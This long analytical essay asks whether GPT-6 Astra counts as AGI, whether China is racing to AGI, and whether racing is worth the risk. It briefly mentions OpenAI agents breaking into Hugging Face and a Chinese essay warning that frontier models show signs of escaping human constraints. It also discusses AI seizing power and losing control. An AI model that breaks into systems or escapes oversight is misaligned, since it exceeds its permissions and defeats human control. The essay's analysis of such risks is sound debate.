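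He was also unsure which model qualified as AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he told reporters, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, he said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one.

OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" but does not claim that it is AGI. According to Information Age, Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while suggesting that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

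Huang was much more direct. "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years," he wrote on X on September 6. "AGI has arrived" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*). It was the third time he had declared AGI, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he was responding to a specific test. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI was already here (Fortune, 2026). He didn't mention that test in September, and nobody has yet seen Astra build such a company.

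Huang stood to gain if people believed his claim that AGI had arrived. Nvidia made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports.

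The AGI Society, which runs an annual conference on the subject, examined both claims a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web disagrees, reporting that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". The AGI Society is probably right, because none of Brockman's published remarks from the briefing contains the phrase, and The Next Web's launch-day report gives it as background just before quoting him.

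### Astra under four definitions

Since Brockman and Huang didn't choose a definition, the table applies four that other people have used.

| Definition | Evidence in favour | Missing or against | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | High scores in programming, mathematics and computer use | A comparison with people across most kinds of work | Not shown |
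| Hassabis, Google DeepMind: everything human minds can do | New results about prime numbers | A theory as original as Einstein's, and an athlete's control of a body | No |
| Amodei, Anthropic: six properties of powerful AI | Mathematics and the use of ordinary software | Great novels, weeks of work alone, millions of fast copies | In part |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: open-ended ability gained through language | It can attempt almost any request put into words | Nothing | Yes, as did the chatbots of 2023 |

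OpenAI has its own test for the first definition, GDPval, which measures how well a model does economically valuable work. Abdullahi noticed that OpenAI had left it out of the launch materials. The company may have had an ordinary reason for this, and the omission doesn't show that the model scored badly. OpenAI did publish other results for office work, including 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam. But those percentages alone don't show whether people would have done better, and the Charter's definition depends on that comparison.

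OpenAI's tables also make it hard to say that AGI arrived with Astra in particular. They show Astra scoring 61.2 on a broad index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 60.9 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Any threshold for AGI on this index that Astra passed and Sol didn't would lie within a 0.3-point gap, and Claude Fable 5.1 would have passed it too. Astra improved far more on some individual tests, so the index may hide a real jump, but then the claim that AGI arrived with Astra depends on which tests matter.

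Hassabis has sometimes described AGI less strictly than he did at Davos. Science Friday quotes him as asking for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This version doesn't require Einstein's abilities, but Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, doubts that Astra meets even this standard. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things "that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This is only a prediction, but it would be easy to check.

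Astra comes closest to Amodei's list in mathematics. Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped lower that figure to 186. It can also operate ordinary software through the screen and ask its user a question while continuing the parts of a task that don't depend on the answer, much as Amodei's good employee would. The fifth property, millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, is much further off. On a test of computer use, Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations and scored 72.6 percent. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the first release, partly because it needed time to add computing capacity for what a spokesperson called "a very large model".

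The case for the fourth definition goes back to a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford. A language model trains on one narrow task, predicting the next word, but to do it well the model has to learn a great deal about the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore considers language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a machine a much broader capacity. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Other researchers think this misses part of what "general" means. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before the companies took up the term, says a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than current models do. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

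People can also credit Astra with things it didn't do. Within days of the launch, OpenAI presented an AI-generated proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. As the AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Someone who combines the best work of several models is describing OpenAI's abilities rather than Astra's. The Charter's plural "systems" arguably permits combining models this way, but OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft did not.

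### Two tests with pass marks

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace arguments like these with a score. The 33 researchers, who include Marcus and Bengio, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide those abilities into ten, drawing on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each of the ten counts for 10 percent of the score, and a system is AGI only at 100 percent. They scored two OpenAI models.

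| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The tests for storing memories cover things most people do without noticing, such as recalling an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day or summarising the end of a story they read yesterday. Both models scored zero on these tests. A later model that also scored zero on them could reach at most 90 percent overall, even if it were perfect at everything else.

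This also makes the total a poor guide to timing. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100 percent in early 2029. But memory storage didn't improve at all in that time, so the line is weak evidence of when the last ten points will come.

On their project page, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for these two models. Astra would certainly do better than GPT-5 on some abilities, but its memory score would depend on what the tester counted as memory. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes through a long job and search its earlier work. Brockman would call that memory, since he regards the method as a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, and they warn against broad tasks that a system might solve "through compensatory strategies". A tester who shared that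 worry might give Astra no credit for the notes.

Hendrycks and colleagues' test leaves out physical skill and specialised knowledge of jobs, and they say it doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. A system could score 100 percent and still lack the knowledge to work as an accountant, just as many well-educated adults lack it.

Marcus's second test comes from a bet about AI. He and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, drew up ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Roytburg's three examples are writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours.

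The eight-out-of-ten rule helps because it fixes the pass mark before anyone runs the test and allows two failures. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. Nearly everyone can laugh at the right moment, but most well-educated adults will never write a screenplay as good as the ten the Academy nominates each year. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by turning to them after helping to write the other definition. The complaint about the tasks is fair, but the accusation is weaker because a person can reasonably want a model to pass both tests. Even so, a company whose model passed only one could still argue with Marcus about whether it had built AGI.

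### One model, two scores

Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished. The test measures how efficiently a player learns a new game as well as whether it wins.

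ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the same model on the same games. The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses, the software around a model during a test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI-adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
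| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes, so it has to rebuild its train of thought from them after every move. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long session. This difference matters more than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapted harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard one at maximum effort. The best adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

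ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the adapted harness is closer to how people played in ARC Prize's study, because they kept their thoughts between moves. OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent with it. The Decoder attributes the low score to the model losing its reasoning after each action.

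It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch table does this by listing Astra's 99.9 percent, from the adapted harness, beside Sol's 7.8 percent, from the standard one, and many reporters repeated the comparison. With both models in the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous improvement for two months.

In the adapted harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. This is impressive, especially since the baseline counts only people who finished the level, and the average tester scored 48 percent overall, according to Abdullahi. But a full score can depend on more than the model. Nvidia had recently reached 100 percent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by adding elaborate memory and tools, but the model scored only about 30 percent without them.

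ARC Prize had warned when it launched the games that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and after testing Astra it said it wasn't claiming the model was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A model fails that definition if there is even one skill that people learn easily and it can't, so success at any number of small games can't prove that a model is AGI.

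By November the best models scored nearly the same on the games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The leaderboard doesn't list which harness was used, but it puts the first Astra at 99.95 percent, far above its standard score, so the newer scores probably come from adapted harnesses too.

### What interest rates can show

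Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, would look for AGI in financial markets. He told Roytburg that share prices are a bad guide because they reflect too many other things. Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent on the first trading day after Huang's post. He prefers real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected annual growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors came to expect 8 percent growth instead of 2, real rates should rise by about 6 points.

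Nothing like that has happened around model releases. Halperin cited work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major releases. Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of this to spending on AI, but Astra added little to the rise.

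His measure has the advantage that no AI company can choose the test. But it reflects what investors expect of the economy, and investors could misjudge a new model or expect companies to adopt it slowly. It might also miss a machine that met Hassabis's definition but was too expensive for most businesses to use. Yields could even fall because investors were frightened of AI and bought government bonds for safety. Bond yields are therefore better evidence that AGI hasn't transformed the economy than that nobody has built it.

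### Facts and the word

Part of this disagreement is only about what "AGI" means. Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis could agree on every grade Astra received and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that such differences are inherent in the subject, because any account of what it would mean for a machine to rival human intelligence involves choices about what to value. In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney makes a similar objection to OpenAI's Charter. She asks why economic value should set the threshold when that places productivity above care and ethical judgement, a question that more testing can't answer.

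The rest of the disagreement is about facts. One simple way to identify it is to ask people to predict the result of a test before anyone runs it. If they expect the same result, they disagree only about the word "AGI". Walsh expects Astra to fail at things an eight-year-old can do. If Brockman expects it to succeed, giving Astra and a few eight-year-olds the same tasks would show within an afternoon which of them is right.

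Four larger measurements would settle most of the factual disputes:

1. Paid work. Testers would draw tasks from the whole economy, in proportion to the hours people spend on them, and give them to the model and to people who do those jobs. Graders wouldn't know whose work they were marking, and the testers would count the time people spent supervising the model. Halperin's own experience shows why. GPT-5.6 moved his music playlists from one service to another, but he had to watch over it for three hours.
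2. Mental abilities. An independent group would run one model through all ten of the faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, and compare it with a large sample of adults who had the same tools.
3. Learning on the job. The model and several new employees would spend a month on the same unfamiliar work, and the testers would compare how much each improved. This would show whether notes are a good enough substitute for human memory.
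4. Scale. The developer would disclose how many copies of the model it can run at once and how fast they work, which would settle the fifth item on Amodei's list.

None of this needs new science, though the first would be expensive. The testers would have to name the model, the harness and the pass mark in advance, so that nobody could count a proof from another system or choose the better of two scores.

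Even perfect measurements might not settle which company built AGI first. Suppose one company's model outperforms people in jobs that pay 55 percent of all wages but account for only 30 percent of working hours, and a year later a rival's model passes 50 percent on both. Both companies could claim to have been first, the original company if the Charter's "most economically valuable work" is measured by wages and the rival if it is measured by hours.

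## Whether China is racing to AGI

Whether China is the rival Washington fears depends on what "race" means. The word combines three claims: that Chinese companies build models close to the best in the world, that some of them are trying to build AGI, and that the Chinese government is directing a push to get there first. There is strong public evidence that the companies' models are competitive, and fairly good evidence that several of the companies want to build AGI. There is little evidence that the government is directing a push, although that claim would best justify an American Manhattan Project.

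### How close Chinese models are

DeepSeek, owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its model R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent one, o1, only four months earlier and had disclosed little about its methods. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that o1 helped OpenAI's rivals just by showing that the approach worked.

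R1 alarmed Washington, where David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It also changed minds in China. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, quotes the investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu as saying that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". A year earlier, he had called AGI's advocates "delusional".

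By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek had strong Chinese competitors. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models tested by Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of how well models find security flaws. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all publish their models' weights and charge a fraction of what comparable American models cost.

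These companies still depend on American technology. Engineers at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The report adds that the best Chinese models still trained largely on hardware comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies used through partners abroad. Chinese developers also learn from American models. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges for training.

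Chinese companies are therefore serious competitors, usually some months behind. American officials describe the gap to suit the occasion. In clips played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Bessent says China is "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warns that America "cannot lose" the AI arms race.

### What the companies want

Several Chinese executives say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said AGI was the company's ultimate goal and pointed out that wages make up half of the world's GDP. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was more doubtful and said nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence.

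Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has described its plans in the most detail. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, wrote to employees about a two-year "Touch High" programme covering long tasks, autonomous groups of agents, models that train themselves, and safety. Two days earlier, the company had sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about US$4 billion), all of which it intends to spend by the end of 2027. In *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”*, 字母榜 (2026) interprets the letter as an explanation of where that money will go. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang called AI that improves itself a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

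Those who doubt that China is racing point to how little its companies spend. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on computing over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but Zhipu's share sale that July brought in twice as much as it had raised before. American companies still spend far more, though spending is a poor measure of ambition when export controls restrict what the money can buy. ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them across small clusters, which suggests that nobody was willing to bet everything on AGI.

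AGI may also mean something different in China. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs define it as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. That definition is hardly more modest than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which also concerns work. The bigger difference seems to be in what Chinese executives expect to happen after AGI. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, suspects that their companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in AGI but not yet in artificial superintelligence. A company with those beliefs could work hard towards AGI without thinking that whoever gets there second has lost.

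### What Beijing has asked for

The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, called for developing 通用人工智能 in the spring of 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The phrase can mean AGI or "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained it as AI that can handle many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. China's industry ministry then invited projects under this heading, along with others on humanoid robots and the metaverse. The ministry wanted data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, about 1 percent of the number in the 100,000-chip clusters American companies were building.

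The Chinese government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor quoted in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, points out that the plan doesn't mention chips either, and says the government understands the importance of both. China had committed $47 billion to the third round of its national chip fund, so the absence of AGI from the plan doesn't mean the government isn't pursuing it. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but only promises to "explore development paths" towards it.

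Transformer makes the better argument that Beijing has made no concerted move to gather computing power in one place. AGI might not need a single enormous cluster, but a government racing to build it would probably stop spreading its scarce chips so thinly.

Two developments in 2026 are some evidence that China is racing to AGI. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues, and investors expect the government to support it. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. But the heads of Chinese labs said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing weights, and Tang argued publicly for openness (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). A government might also part-own a lab and limit foreign access to models to protect a valuable industry, whether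 or not it was pursuing AGI.

### The sceptics' case

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against the idea of a race with China in his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He argues that almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of the story is in the West, and that many of them profit from it. He says the existing race to AGI is mostly between US companies.

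In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably could not reach it. The country's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a programme like the Manhattan Project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reached a similar conclusion that October in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing, although this point would be weaker if Beijing limited its best models.

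These sources are less independent than they appear. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Transformer's history draws on a study he wrote with its author and editor. ChinaTalk also found the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but warned that this was a snapshot of early 2025. Since then, the claim about Beijing has held up fairly well. The claim that the race is mostly American has held up less well, because Zhipu is now raising billions for work it openly describes as a route to AGI.

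Arbel and Tokson's objection applies whatever China wants. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line, and that knowledge about it leaks through published papers, departing employees, copying and espionage. By their reasoning, an American company that speeds up also speeds up its Chinese rivals, as OpenAI did with o1. They concede that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but those leads depend on factories and practical skills that are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

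They also worry that talk of a race could start one, even if China isn't racing now. If the United States invests faster because it fears China, Chinese officials may see a threat and respond, and Americans can then cite the response as proof that they were right. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that America's AI Action Plan, with its talk of "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

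### How the China race reached Washington

According to Transformer, American fears of losing to China began with the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. Companies with quite different aims soon found the story of a race useful.

| When | Who | Message | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman, for OpenAI | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
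| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, for Facebook | Restrictions would make America fall behind Chinese companies | Lighter regulation after a privacy scandal |
| Early 2020s | Palantir and Scale AI | America's military had to adopt AI faster than its adversaries | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI, which paid both companies |
| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | The bill's defeat |
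| 2025 | Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | Bad policies could give China "global AI superiority" | Sympathetic candidates in office |

Altman's claim about a Chinese AGI project is the most doubtful of these. China did have a plan in 2017, but it described a national industry, and an American official who looked into the supposed AGI project concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Still, Musk's private email about China in July 2017 suggests that some of the fear at OpenAI was sincere.

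Others had reasons to believe in the race before they could profit from it. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind Biden's chip controls, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research institutes that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It had also given OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic, so its concerns and its connections pointed the same way. (It is now called Coefficient Giving, and is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

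Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion. His motives are hard to judge, because he profits if people accept his forecast, but someone who sincerely believed it would probably make the same investments.

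Commercial interests explain the policies companies propose better than they explain the fear of falling behind China. Anthropic and Nvidia both cite competition with China, but Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of the country, while Nvidia, which makes them, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". People with no commercial stake also had good reason to worry after R1 showed that an American lead could shrink to a few months.

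### Beijing's warnings in November 2026

On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The government had already been working on a general AI law since 2023.

A stronger statement followed on November 16 in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. 青 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article adds that AI could develop goals people didn't intend, and even threaten human survival, during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi's website repeated the passage on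 November 27 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*.

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest is about poorer countries' lack of access to AI, the slowness of international rule-making, and unnamed countries that impose export controls. The essay calls for AI to remain under human control but doesn't propose slowing it down. It suggests that countries cooperate first on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), had also called loss of control a real risk. It blamed America's market-led approach and rejected giving up AI development.

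The Qiushi essay shows that people in the Party's intellectual establishment take an intelligence explosion seriously enough to write about it in the Party's journal. This slightly weakens the argument that Beijing isn't racing because it doesn't believe in one. But the essay can't show whether China's leaders want to avoid an intelligence explosion or reach one first under tighter control, because a government could fear the technology and pursue it anyway, as Amodei does. The essay also may not represent official policy. In July, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators still mainly used "safety" to mean control of information, and that the labs barely prioritized the risk of losing control of AI.

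Diplomacy also leaves it unclear whether China is racing to AGI. After meeting Xi on November 19, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Two governments might agree on such rules because neither wants a race, or because both want to make one less dangerous.

### What would settle the question

Speeches and plans can't settle what Beijing wants, because the same words can describe a better chatbot, a more efficient factory or a project to build AGI. Four kinds of evidence would be more informative:

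1. Budgets. The government would set aside money specifically for training frontier models. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, about $28 billion a year, but the money also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing, so the total reveals little about AGI.
2. Computing power. Officials would take chips from many small users and give them to one or two labs, or reserve most of Huawei's output for them.
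3. Procurement. Ministries would pay for systems that do open-ended research, including research on AI itself. Contracts for traffic control or hospital records would point to ordinary industrial use.
4. Secrecy. DeepSeek or another leading lab would stop publishing its weights on government orders, and its researchers would stop publishing their methods.

A government could hide some of this, but a large cluster needs a lot of electricity. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts. Foreign analysts could probably find a site that large, although they would still have to learn what it was training. Budgets and chip allocations would help them tell a national AGI project from a very large cloud-computing business.

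## Whether being first is worth the risk

Winning a race to AGI is worth a large risk only if the winner's advantage lasts. If a rival can build an equally good system six months later, the winner has gained only six months. Supporters of racing usually have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the idea of a race depends on such an advantage.

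### Four steps from AGI to domination

The first developer of AGI could dominate its rivals only if it also improved its AI much faster than they improved theirs, protected it from theft, stopped others from copying it, and used it to gain power before they reacted.

Fast self-improvement could turn a small lead into a big one. If AI took over AI research and made it 20 times faster, a company's three-month lead would be worth five years of work at the old pace. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would advance over ten times as fast. The main reason for doubt is that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes catching up easier than pushing ahead. Better algorithms might escape this limit. But the faster and less carefully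 AI builds its successors, the more likely people are to lose control of them, in which case no country would have the advantage.

Theft could also erase a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security on which only the top level withstands attacks by the best-funded states, and AI companies are probably at level two or three. A state that stole a model's weights would save the whole cost of training it. But AI may help companies find and fix security weaknesses, and if progress is very fast, a stolen model may be out of date within months.

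Even without theft, a rival can catch up by hiring the leader's staff or by training its own model on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. The leader can make distillation harder by keeping its best models for internal use, as OpenAI did with the model that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. But the leader then gives up revenue it may need to build its next model.

The step from better AI to power over other countries is the most speculative. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways AI might neutralise nuclear weapons: by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or by building a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. An army also needs many drones and missiles, which factories take time to make. Meanwhile,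 a frightened rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also considers whether AGI would mainly make destructive weapons available to more people. If it did, arriving first wouldn't bring a monopoly on power.

If the four steps were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of success, the leader would have about a 24 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. They probably aren't independent, because very fast progress makes theft and copying less useful, so the chance could be higher. Even a 24 percent chance would frighten most governments. Doubts about whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage therefore weaken the case for racing but don't refute it.

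### The argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that an actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI are "primarily driven" by the goal of getting there faster than others. They use "AGI Racing" for the view that racing is in the interest of major actors, most often the US government. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive domain. They find four assumptions behind the view: AGI is feasible soon, an actor that controls it while competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage, and some other actor is racing or probably will. These are close to the first four premises of the Washington case for winning. They begin by granting all four assumptions and argue that racing would still be a mistake.

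One objection is that racing makes a catastrophe at least as bad as 100 million deaths more likely. The objection is based on five dangers: AI that seizes power, people who use obedient AI to seize power, a preventive war by a country that fears losing the race, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. If each had a 3 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 14 percent. Technical alignment research can remove only the first danger. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however good the models are.

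Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing down would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value if the race keeps a company from stopping when a model fails them.

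They also argue that racing would bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect, for the reasons above. A country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but a lead of one level probably wouldn't be enough.

Their last objection is that supporters neglect the alternatives. Countries could cooperate by setting common safety rules, inspecting large computing clusters and imposing sanctions on countries that cheat. They could also try deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation but are undecided about deterrence. Attacks on data centres wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, and a government that wrongly believed a rival was about to win might fire missiles.

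The argument takes the form of a game between two countries, with payoffs that change as the argument develops. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Racing supporters' view | After adding the dangers | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
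| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supporters see the countries as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. With cooperation, the game becomes a stag hunt, where each country does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same.

This argument depends mostly on cooperation. Even after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the dangers and question the benefits of winning, racing is never worse than holding back. It has the same value if the rival holds back and a higher value if the rival races. Holding back becomes the better choice only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which assumes a working agreement.

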